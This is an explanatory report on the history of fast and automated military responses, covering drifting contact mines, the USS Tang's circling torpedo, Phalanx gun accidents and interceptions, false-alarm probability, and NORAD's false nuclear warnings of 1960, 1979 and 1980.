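# Fast and automated military responses in history, and what they show about machine-paced warfare

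## What does it mean for a machine to set the pace of a military response?

Since before modern artificial intelligence, armed forces have used weapons that fire without an order at the moment of firing, and warning systems that leave people only minutes to give one. A contact mine explodes when any ship, friendly or enemy, touches it. Since about 1980, warships have carried radar-directed guns that can find and shoot at an incoming missile without any action by the crew. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built networks of radars and satellites to detect a nuclear attack while the missiles were still in the air, so that a leader could respond before they landed. Some of these weapons have killed people who were not the intended targets, and some of these networks have given false alarms.

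A machine sets the pace of a military response when the equipment and the threat determine how much time a person has to act, regardless of how much time the decision needs. Sometimes the machine fires by itself and a person can at most stop it, as with a ship's automatic gun. In other cases, such as a nuclear warning centre, the machine only sounds an alarm and people make the whole decision, but they have limited time once the alarm sounds.

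### The steps of a response

Any armed response to an attack has four steps: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, and firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes how these steps work in practice. A search radar picks up an object, and a computer works out its course and speed. The combat system then keeps a track, a record of the object's position, speed, height and assumed identity. To identify the object, the system compares the track with the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft. Many systems also send a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer, an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). A missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken.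 The crew then consults its rules of engagement, the orders that state when a commander may open fire. If there are several targets, the computer ranks them. Finally, a launcher releases a missile or a gun fires.

Machines first took over the calculations. As aircraft grew faster between the world wars, gunners had less time to work out where to aim, and during the Second World War the US Navy funded computers that calculated an attacker's distance and path. One of its gunsights corrected automatically for the target's movement, but a sailor still had to track the aircraft by hand and decide whether to fire. In the Battle of Britain, radar gave earlier warning, but headquarters staff filtered and plotted the reports before any squadron acted on them.

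Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles also led militaries to automate the later steps of a response. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles, navies concluded that their existing defences reacted too slowly. The United States later introduced Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for the last few kilometres of a ship's defence. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at targets within limits that people have set beforehand. Bode and Watts count more than 850 produced for over twenty states by 2017. More recently, the sorting of radar contacts has also become more automated. *Beyond the horizon* (Taylor, 2025), a trade-press article, describes AI software that separates threats from false alarms in seconds rather than minutes.

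When a machine sets the pace, the timing of the human decision also shifts, though less obviously. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne wrote that crews facing fast missiles near a hostile coast should manage their weapons through rules set in advance, because they could not react to each threat as it came. People still make decisions in such a system, but they make them hours or months early, about a kind of target they have not yet met.

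### Who has to act for the weapon to fire

Authors use different terms for how crew and machine share the work. This report uses the clear definitions in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with US Army air defences. Under manual control, people perform most or all of the task. Under in-the-loop control, they keep certain key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under supervisory control, or "on the loop" control, the system runs every part of the operation automatically while a person sets its goals, watches, and steps in when necessary. Under autonomy, in Hawley's strict sense, no one can step in.

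Whether a machine sets the pace for a particular weapon depends in practice on what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the machine tracks targets and makes recommendations, but the weapon doesn't fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at whatever meets its programmed criteria unless a person stops it. Patriot, the US Army missile system that Hawley worked on, has both modes.

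Bode and Watts use a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level of human control, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting any attack. At the next three levels, a person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests, approves a target that the program has selected, or has a limited time to veto the program's choice. At the lowest level, the program attacks without human involvement. Bode and Watts classify approving a program's choice as "on the loop", whereas Hawley would call it "in the loop". The disagreement is partly about terminology, but they argue that approval and veto become hard to tell apart at machine speed, because an operator with a few seconds and no independent information can do little except accept the program's choice.

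*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that supervision is also limited by the time a person needs to correct a fault. The harm a faulty weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. A supervisor often learns of a fault only from its first bad result, and then needs time to understand what has gone wrong. If a weapon takes on a new target every three seconds and its supervisor needs twelve seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and press the stop button, four more engagements can begin in that time. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon would have stopped after the first shot to wait for approval, although a crew that trusted the machine might well have given it. Hawley goes further than Scharre and considers it, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

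### How much time there is

The seconds available to a ship follow from the curve of the earth. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon for most of its flight, and radar waves travel in nearly straight lines. National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) notes that such missiles fly within a few metres of the surface and may escape detection until they are very close. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, a standard approximation for the greatest range at which a radar can detect an object is

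distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height).

For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 3 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 1.73), or about 26 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 85 seconds. At 850 m/s it needs about 30 seconds. The faster speed is realistic, since the US Navy has a practice target that flies at 2.6 times the speed of sound only 13 feet (4 m) above the waves, according to NAVAIR's *GQM-163A Supersonic Sea Skimming Target (SSST)*. Doubling the radar's height to 40 m adds only about 9 seconds against the fast missile. These times are best cases because they assume that the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon, and waves or a nearby coast can hide it for longer.

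The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking, because the ship's own interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose the interceptor also averages 850 m/s. If it launches 10 seconds after detection, it meets the fast missile about 8.5 km from the ship. If it launches after 20 seconds, they meet just over 4 km away, and after 30 seconds it is too late to launch. Ousborne worried about this shrinking distance because debris from a missile destroyed at very short range can still hit the ship. For comparison, Bode and Watts report that the S-400, a Russian long-range air defence system, has an estimated response time of 9 to 10 seconds, which is too short for officers to hold a discussion.

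Nuclear warning allows more time. A land-based intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes or less. In that time, people must detect the attack, check the warning, confer with the leader and pass on orders. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to argue and to telephone someone, which a frigate's crew cannot do, but it is very short for deciding whether to fire nuclear missiles.

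### Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not taking place. Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough, and invented round numbers show why. Let an attack come on 1 day in 100,000. Let the detector catch 99% of attacks, and let it raise a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, about 274 years, there will be one attack, which the detector will almost certainly catch. There will also be about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

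(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. An officer who knew only that the detector is "99% accurate" could easily suppose the reverse.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 day in 100, the same alarm from the same equipment is real about 91% of the time. Taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis is therefore rational, but it is also dangerous, because the 1 in 100 is somebody's estimate. If fear has inflated that estimate, the alarm will seem to confirm the fear. A second detector is a sounder way to gain confidence. In the peacetime example, if a second detector of the same quality also reports an attack, the probability rises from 1% to about 91%, provided that the two err independently, which two screens fed by one faulty computer would not.

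### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

A defence can err by firing at something that is not attacking or by failing to fire at something that is. With the same equipment, reducing one error tends to increase the other. If engineers set a radar to ignore faint echoes, it will report fewer seabirds but miss more missiles. Requiring a second confirmation protects airliners but delays the response by seconds. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but somebody must still decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

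The choice depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *M* the loss from holding fire against a real attack, and *W* the loss from firing when there is none. If firing would prevent *M*, it has the better expected result when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*). A captain who thinks losing the ship is ten times worse than firing wrongly should shoot at anything with more than about a 9% chance of being a missile. In an empty stretch of sea in wartime, where a wrong shot wastes only ammunition, the threshold is close to zero and automatic mode makes sense. Under a busy air route, the threshold is higher because a wrong shot may kill hundreds of people. The assumption that firing prevents the loss matters for nuclear weapons, because launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads and saves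 only the missiles they would have destroyed on the ground.

Armed forces do not always decide calmly how much to leave to a machine. In 2003, after Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so in Hawley's judgement the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. Hawley criticises automatic mode but accepts that some attacks require it, because operators who insist on checking each missile may be overwhelmed when many arrive together.

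### The cases and the gaps in the record

Three kinds of failure recur in this history. The first is firing at the wrong target, as when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. When the victims are one's own or allied forces, this is called friendly fire, or fratricide in military reports. The second is defending too late, as when two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 before the ship had fired at either. The third is a false warning that nearly sets off a response, as when American computers showed Soviet missile attacks that did not exist. The number of deaths is a poor measure of how serious these failures were, because the false nuclear warnings killed nobody but could have led to by far the greatest loss of life.

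It is much harder to establish how often such failures happen than what happened in each one. An official inquiry usually follows when an airliner is shot down, but a watch in which the machine ignored every airliner produces only a log entry. Hawley's figures for Patriot in 2003 are unusual in including a total. He counts 11 engagements, two of which were fratricides. That total covers only the occasions when a battery fired, and no one can work out the risk to a given flight without also knowing how many aircraft passed safely.

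Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record altogether. Bode and Watts point out that governments keep many capabilities and rules of engagement secret, so outsiders may know that a weapon has an automatic mode but not whether crews use it. Defence ministries and manufacturers have little reason to publish failed tests, which could also put off the manufacturers' customers. For the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of "close calls" in which Patriot's automatic mode nearly led to fratricide. Missing reports of near misses make the machines look safer than they were, while missing reports of uneventful service make them look more dangerous, and nobody can tell from the public record which gap is larger.

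## What has happened when weapons were left to fire by themselves?

The simplest weapon that fires without an order is the contact mine, which explodes when any ship touches it. The common form around 1900 was a buoyant case of explosive held below the surface by a chain and anchor. People controlled what it hit only by choosing where to lay it, and they lost that control if the mine drifted away.

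### Mines that broke loose

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two navies anchored some 3,000 to 5,000 mines in and around the harbour of Port Arthur, a Russian base in northern China. Many later drifted away. According to a US Navy memorandum attached to a diplomatic letter in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906), the sea corroded or wore through their mooring chains, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather, but if it broke near the bottom, the chain's weight pulled the mine under, out of sight. Sailors reported about 100 to 150 drifting mines to harbour officials on the Chinese coast, who warned other ships of the positions. The Navy considered this a small percentage of the mines adrift.

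The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China between 1904 and 1906. Seven were Japanese or Russian. The other 12 were from neutral countries, with five from China, four from Britain, two from Germany and one from the United States. At least three of the 19 sank in 1906, after the two sides had made peace. In September 1905, a squadron of American warships passed about five miles off the Shantung Promontory on its way to Shanghai. An hour later, a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, and 16 people died.

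A list of ships leaves out most small boats. *The Peace Conference* (The Press, 1907) reported China's statement that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors during the war. China was then arguing for restrictions on mines, and its figure is harder to check than a list of ships.

Scharre divides control over an automatic machine into the ability to predict how it will behave where it is used and the ability to correct it when it behaves differently. A navy that anchored a contact mine could predict its behavior but could no longer correct it. Once the chain broke, the navy couldn't predict its behavior either. The mine could float for months, and when a ship touched it, no one had time to intervene.

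It was also hard to assign blame afterwards. The Spectator (1904) reported that when Americans objected to mines in the open sea, the Russians replied that no rule forbade them, and that in any case the floating mines must have broken loose from moorings within three miles of the shore. The State Department thought it pointless to make the responsible country pay for damage to neutral ships, because nobody could establish responsibility in a particular case.

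The remaining issue was the design of the mine. The US Navy opposed a complete ban because mines protected a long coastline at little cost. According to its memorandum, American harbour defences used both mines that a person could fire at will and mines that fired on contact, and pilots guided ships through. But the Navy was certain that engineers could make a contact mine that became harmless when it broke loose, and it argued that neutral countries had a right to insist on one.

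Hague Convention VIII of 1907 adopted this idea. According to the text reproduced by the U.S. State Department, it forbids anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose and torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. The one-hour limit addressed one of the Navy's objections to an earlier proposal, which had allowed such mines to stay live for "a limited time" without specifying a length.

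Other provisions were much weaker. Countries that did not yet have mines of the required design had only to convert their stock "as soon as possible". Countries had to announce the location of unwatched minefields only when military needs allowed. The rules bound the parties in a war only if every country fighting in it had joined. The convention entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), but it has never strictly applied in any war. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, considered the mining campaigns of both world wars ample proof that the convention was inadequate. The convention also leaves out most modern mines, which respond to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure rather than to contact. Its lasting influence has been on customary law, the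 rules that states come to accept through practice.

### The submarine that sank itself

A torpedo is under its crew's control until launch. On the night of 24 October 1944, in the Formosa Strait, the American submarine USS *Tang* had two torpedoes left and a damaged Japanese transport to finish off. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report based on survivors' accounts, the crew spent about an hour checking both torpedoes. They pulled them partly out of their tubes, inspected the gyroscopes that kept them on course, and confirmed that the steering moved freely.

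The first torpedo ran straight towards the transport. The second turned sharply left as soon as it came out of the tube, leaping in and out of the water, and came round in a tight circle. Its wake glowed in the dark, so the men on the bridge could watch it turn. The submarine went to emergency speed and tried to swing its stern clear, but the torpedo hit the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. USSVI, an American submarine veterans' organisation, reports that 78 died and nine survived.

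The torpedo had a safety device, a small propeller turned by the water flowing past, which armed the warhead only after a run of about 200 yards (180 m), or some 12 seconds. This protected a submarine from a torpedo travelling away from it. But the device measured the distance the torpedo had run, and a torpedo moving in a tight circle can run 200 yards without being 200 yards from the submarine. The warhead had been armed for about eight seconds when the torpedo hit *Tang*.

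The torpedo had an electric motor and steering gear meant to hold a set course, with no ability to seek a target. No one could send it a command after launch, so it was autonomous in Hawley's strict sense. The men on the bridge noticed the fault almost at once, much sooner than most supervisors do, but all they could do was move the submarine. At its starting speed of about six knots, *Tang* needed roughly half a minute to travel its own length of 95 m. The Navy concluded that the evasive turn had only made the torpedo hit farther aft. The Hague rule on torpedoes would not have helped either, because it concerns what happens after a miss.

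### How Phalanx selects a target and fires

Unlike a mine or a torpedo, a Phalanx system stays next to its crew, who can switch it off. It has two radars, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on one mount. In automatic mode, it follows these steps.

1. The search radar scans the area around the ship and measures the distance, direction and speed of each object it detects.
2. The computer tests whether the object is coming closer, whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it could turn sharply enough to hit the ship.
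3. If the object passes these tests, the tracking radar follows it and the gun turns towards it.
4. The computer calculates where the object will be when the bullets arrive, and the gun fires at that point.
5. The tracking radar then follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between them.
6. The gun stops when the object no longer counts as a threat, and the search continues.

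The prediction in the fourth step matters because the bullets take time to arrive. Phalanx rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 m/s. At that speed they take about 1.4 seconds to reach a target 1.5 km away, and in that time a missile flying at 300 m/s moves more than 400 m. Phalanx makes up for errors in the prediction by correcting its aim based on the bullets' actual path.

The tests check how an object is moving, not whose it is. Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at a suitable speed can pass every test. The crew has to avoid shooting at it by choosing when to allow automatic fire. Later versions also have infrared and video cameras, which help a sailor identify a target by eye.

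Phalanx has an automatic mode because the gun has so little time to fire. *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a Los Angeles Times guide to ship defences from the 1991 Gulf War, placed Phalanx at the last mile, closer in than a ship's missiles, larger guns and decoys. The gun's effective range is just under 1.5 km. A missile at 300 m/s crosses that distance in about five seconds, and one at 850 m/s in less than two. An operator could easily use up all of that time recognising the missile, deciding what to do and pressing a button.

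The same speed makes a mistake hard to stop. Early versions of the Phalanx fired 50 rounds a second and later ones fire 75, so even a supervisor who reacts in two seconds stops an early version only after it has fired 100 rounds. Bode and Watts describe a general change in air defence from active control to passive supervision, and conclude that it leaves operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

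Bullets that miss are also a hazard. They can travel up to about 5.5 km, nearly four times the gun's effective range, and the computer's threat tests don't check what is behind the target.

### Three Phalanx accidents

On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS *El Paso* was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Atlantic, about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit a target drone, but the falling drone still met the gun's criteria for a threat, so the gun fired at it again. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, another ship in the exercise, killing its navigator and injuring another sailor.

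A person could in principle have stopped the second burst, but an object dropped from 100 m reaches the water in about four and a half seconds. In that time, a supervisor would have had to realise that the gun was engaging wreckage, notice that *Iwo Jima* was in the line of fire, and act. It would have been much easier to keep other ships out of that line before the exercise began. Scharre calls automatic systems brittle, meaning that they follow their programming even when it no longer suits the situation. The falling wreck is a good example, since it still moved like a target but no longer endangered anyone.

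The next accident happened during a real attack. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi shore battery fired an anti-ship missile towards American and British warships off Kuwait. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres that reflect radar and can draw a missile away from a ship. The frigate USS *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun fired at *Missouri*'s chaff, and four rounds hit the battleship, injuring no one. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the Iraqi missile with one of its own.

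The decoy worked by producing a strong radar echo, which *Jarrett*'s radar also picked up. According to the newspaper's guide, ships use chaff and electronic jamming at less than two miles and Phalanx at one mile, so both defences operate within the same few seconds. *Jarrett*'s crew could have ordered the gun to hold fire, but with a missile in the air they had good reason not to. They also had very little time, since the gun fires four rounds in less than a tenth of a second. To be safer, the two ships would have had to agree beforehand what each would do if the other launched chaff.

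In the third case, a person gave the order to fire. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri*. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the destroyer's crew were meant to identify the aircraft and then find and shoot at the target behind it. The target contained radar-reflecting material to make it easier to detect. The Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and set its engines on fire. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from *Yūgiri* picked them up within minutes.

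Early accounts blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, but investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within range. Whether he could have timed the order safely depends on how far the target was behind the aircraft, which is disputed. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese defence official said that the cable was only 100 m long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 m/s, the American figure puts the target about 23 seconds behind, which is long enough for an attentive officer to let the aircraft pass. The Japanese figure gives a gap of little more than half a second, too short for anyone to time the order, and the fault would then lie mainly with whoever approved so short a cable.

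The guns in these two accidents were automatic in different ways. *Jarrett*'s gun selected a target and fired without an order for that particular shot. *Yūgiri*'s officer gave an order but could not make sure that the gun would aim at the object he had in mind. Requiring a person's approval might have prevented the first accident, but it did not prevent the second, because approving the shot did not determine the target.

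### What the guns have stopped

The best-known combat success of a shipboard Phalanx came more than forty years after the gun entered service. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx in the Red Sea to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. American officials said the missile had come within about a mile of the ship, a distance a typical subsonic missile covers in five or six seconds.

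That interception is good evidence that the gun can save a ship after longer-range defences have failed, but weaker evidence for automatic mode. A crew already tracking a missile and ready to fire may be able to authorise a burst in five seconds. It would have much less chance against a supersonic missile, or one that first appears at close range.

Failing to fire can also kill far more people than these guns have killed by mistake. The three accidents killed one person in total. Two missiles hit USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 people, and the ship's Phalanx never fired. The gun might have missed the missiles, but the comparison explains why navies kept the weapon after each accident.

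*El Paso* and *Yūgiri* were in exercises, so no missile threatened either ship and a wrong shot could only do harm. *Jarrett*'s crew faced a real missile, so automatic mode was a reasonable choice despite the bad result. A navy can therefore remove much of the risk without giving up automatic mode by keeping people and friendly ships well away from the gun in training and using automatic fire only when an attack is likely.

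It can also limit how far a missed shot remains dangerous, as the Hague delegates tried to do with mines. The US Army adapted Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells, which meant firing over places where people lived. The land version therefore uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Ships still fire solid tungsten rounds, which are better at piercing a missile's warhead, and those that miss stay dangerous until they fall into the sea.

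## How did American computers come to report Soviet attacks that were not happening?

Only people could order an attack in response to an alarm from the American missile warning system, which never had an automatic mode. But the computers passed warnings automatically from one command post to the next, and bomber crews had to prepare for take-off as soon as a warning appeared. False data could therefore set forces moving before anyone had decided whether to believe it.

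### From the sensor to the command post

By 1979 the United States could detect a missile in flight in two ways. Satellites picked up the heat of its motor shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), all of this data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: one in the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's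 results with the sensor data.

Officers assessed a warning in up to three kinds of conference call. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, and the military began taking steps to protect its forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one by the time the senators reported in October 1980.

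Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Many concerned harmless sources of heat or sensors that operators had just adjusted, so the total is not a count of false alarms. Another 147 conferences, about two a week, dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference. The senators couldn't count the false messages that faulty computers and communications equipment had produced, because NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year.

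These warnings were all false, so a duty officer had good reason to doubt the next one, but that doubt could have delayed the response to a real attack.

### Two kinds of sensor, and the time they need

The main protection against error was dual phenomenology, the military's term for the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree. A satellite can register another source of heat as a rocket motor, and a radar can register a piece of space debris as a warhead, but both errors are unlikely to happen at the same moment. The two sensors are therefore almost as independent as the detectors in the earlier example.

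A president who waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning would lose 10 to 15 minutes. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile from Soviet territory and the northern radars about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. Wright (2015) estimated in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that a president would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide whether to launch. The system that the United States built in the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast.

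The delay matters mainly under launch on warning. A president willing to wait until warheads had landed could still retaliate with missiles from submarines, and Wright argued for taking the land-based missiles off high alert for that reason. Yet the National Security Archive (2019) found that successive administrations kept the option of a prompt launch. A directive by President Reagan included launch on warning in nuclear planning partly to keep Moscow "uncertain". Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, believed that an important safeguard was weakened when prompt launch entered the war plans in the late 1970s, because planners then relied less on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

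### The moon over Thule, October 1960

In 1960 there were no warning satellites to check the radars against. The first northern radar station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, it had four fixed antennas, each larger than a football field. The plans also included radars that would reduce false alarms by tracking individual objects, but a spending limit had delayed them, and construction of the first one at Thule began only that October. The Air Force had asked for a network that could reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but its engineers had not thought of the moon.

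On 5 October, the Thule station reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to Wright. Its radar pulses had bounced off the rising moon, 240,000 miles away, and returned after 2.6 seconds. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the edge of the Thule radars' expected range, takes only about 0.03 seconds. If a radar sends more pulses before a late echo arrives, it may match the echo to a more recent pulse and place the object much too close. The 99.9% could at best have described how closely the echoes resembled those of missiles. It could not account for an object the designers had overlooked, or for how unlikely an attack was that day.

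Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that bombers stood ready on their runways while air bases waited for orders. In its account, Brainerd Holmes, who worked on the radar project, was at home in bed when the telephone rang, and he recognised from a description of the signals that the radar had detected the moon. Wright found that some versions of the story describe a calm check of the equipment and others a "sense of panic". Neither Wright nor Time recorded how long the alarm lasted. Scientists corrected the fault within a few weeks.

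### Colonel Odom's call, October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command post telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported that a submarine-launched missile was due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

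The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was part of a rocket falling out of orbit.

This memo stayed secret until 2013, and the National Security Archive published it with related records in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The memo shows that "high confidence" did not reliably indicate an attack. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence. It had accurately tracked a real object but had not established what it was, and that object too was falling from orbit.

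Odom also pointed out that faster communications would not have solved the problem. The White House switchboard could have connected Carter immediately, but he would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

### A simulated attack on live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The data came from a simulation, but the computers sent it automatically to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an account by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, which said that NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and that the Pentagon's command post convened a threat assessment conference.

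Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that NORAD's display disagreed with the data they were receiving directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the conference concluded that there was no attack.

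By then ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, as had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war. It left without the president or the Secretary of Defense.

Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Brown assured Carter that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* states that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the New York Times, mentions a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown had better access to military records, but he was trying to reassure the president. He suggested telling the public that the incident had stayed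 entirely "within the command and control community", although the same report to Carter acknowledged that fighters had taken off.

The cause is also uncertain. Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats this version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion and says that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow passed into the regular warning display. A State Department briefing for American allies mentioned part of a test tape, which may explain why there are two versions. NORAD's commander wrote four months later that he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error, and he later acknowledged that NORAD could not reproduce the error.

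In either version, NORAD was handling simulated attacks on the same computers it used to detect real ones. It had recognised the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million to set up a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

The best-known story about this alarm is the least certain. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his 1996 memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back with a count of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. He had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski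 and published it 17 years after the event. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November 1979, but the hour and the count of 2,200 look more like the alarm of 3 June 1980, so he may have combined the two.

On 14 November, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He told his superiors that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

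### A failing chip, June 1980

The next serious false alarm began with the messages that NORAD continuously sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications computer began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody reacted, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

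The fault returned on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and the count quickly jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
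| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and its duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed, and a threat assessment conference begins |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers from one another. The bomber crews had shut down their engines but were still in their aircraft when the second wave of false missiles appeared. Ending the alarm took much longer. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and its staff could not see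 what their computers were sending to everyone else.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference mainly to end the confusion by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically led to protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position in Maryland but did not take off.

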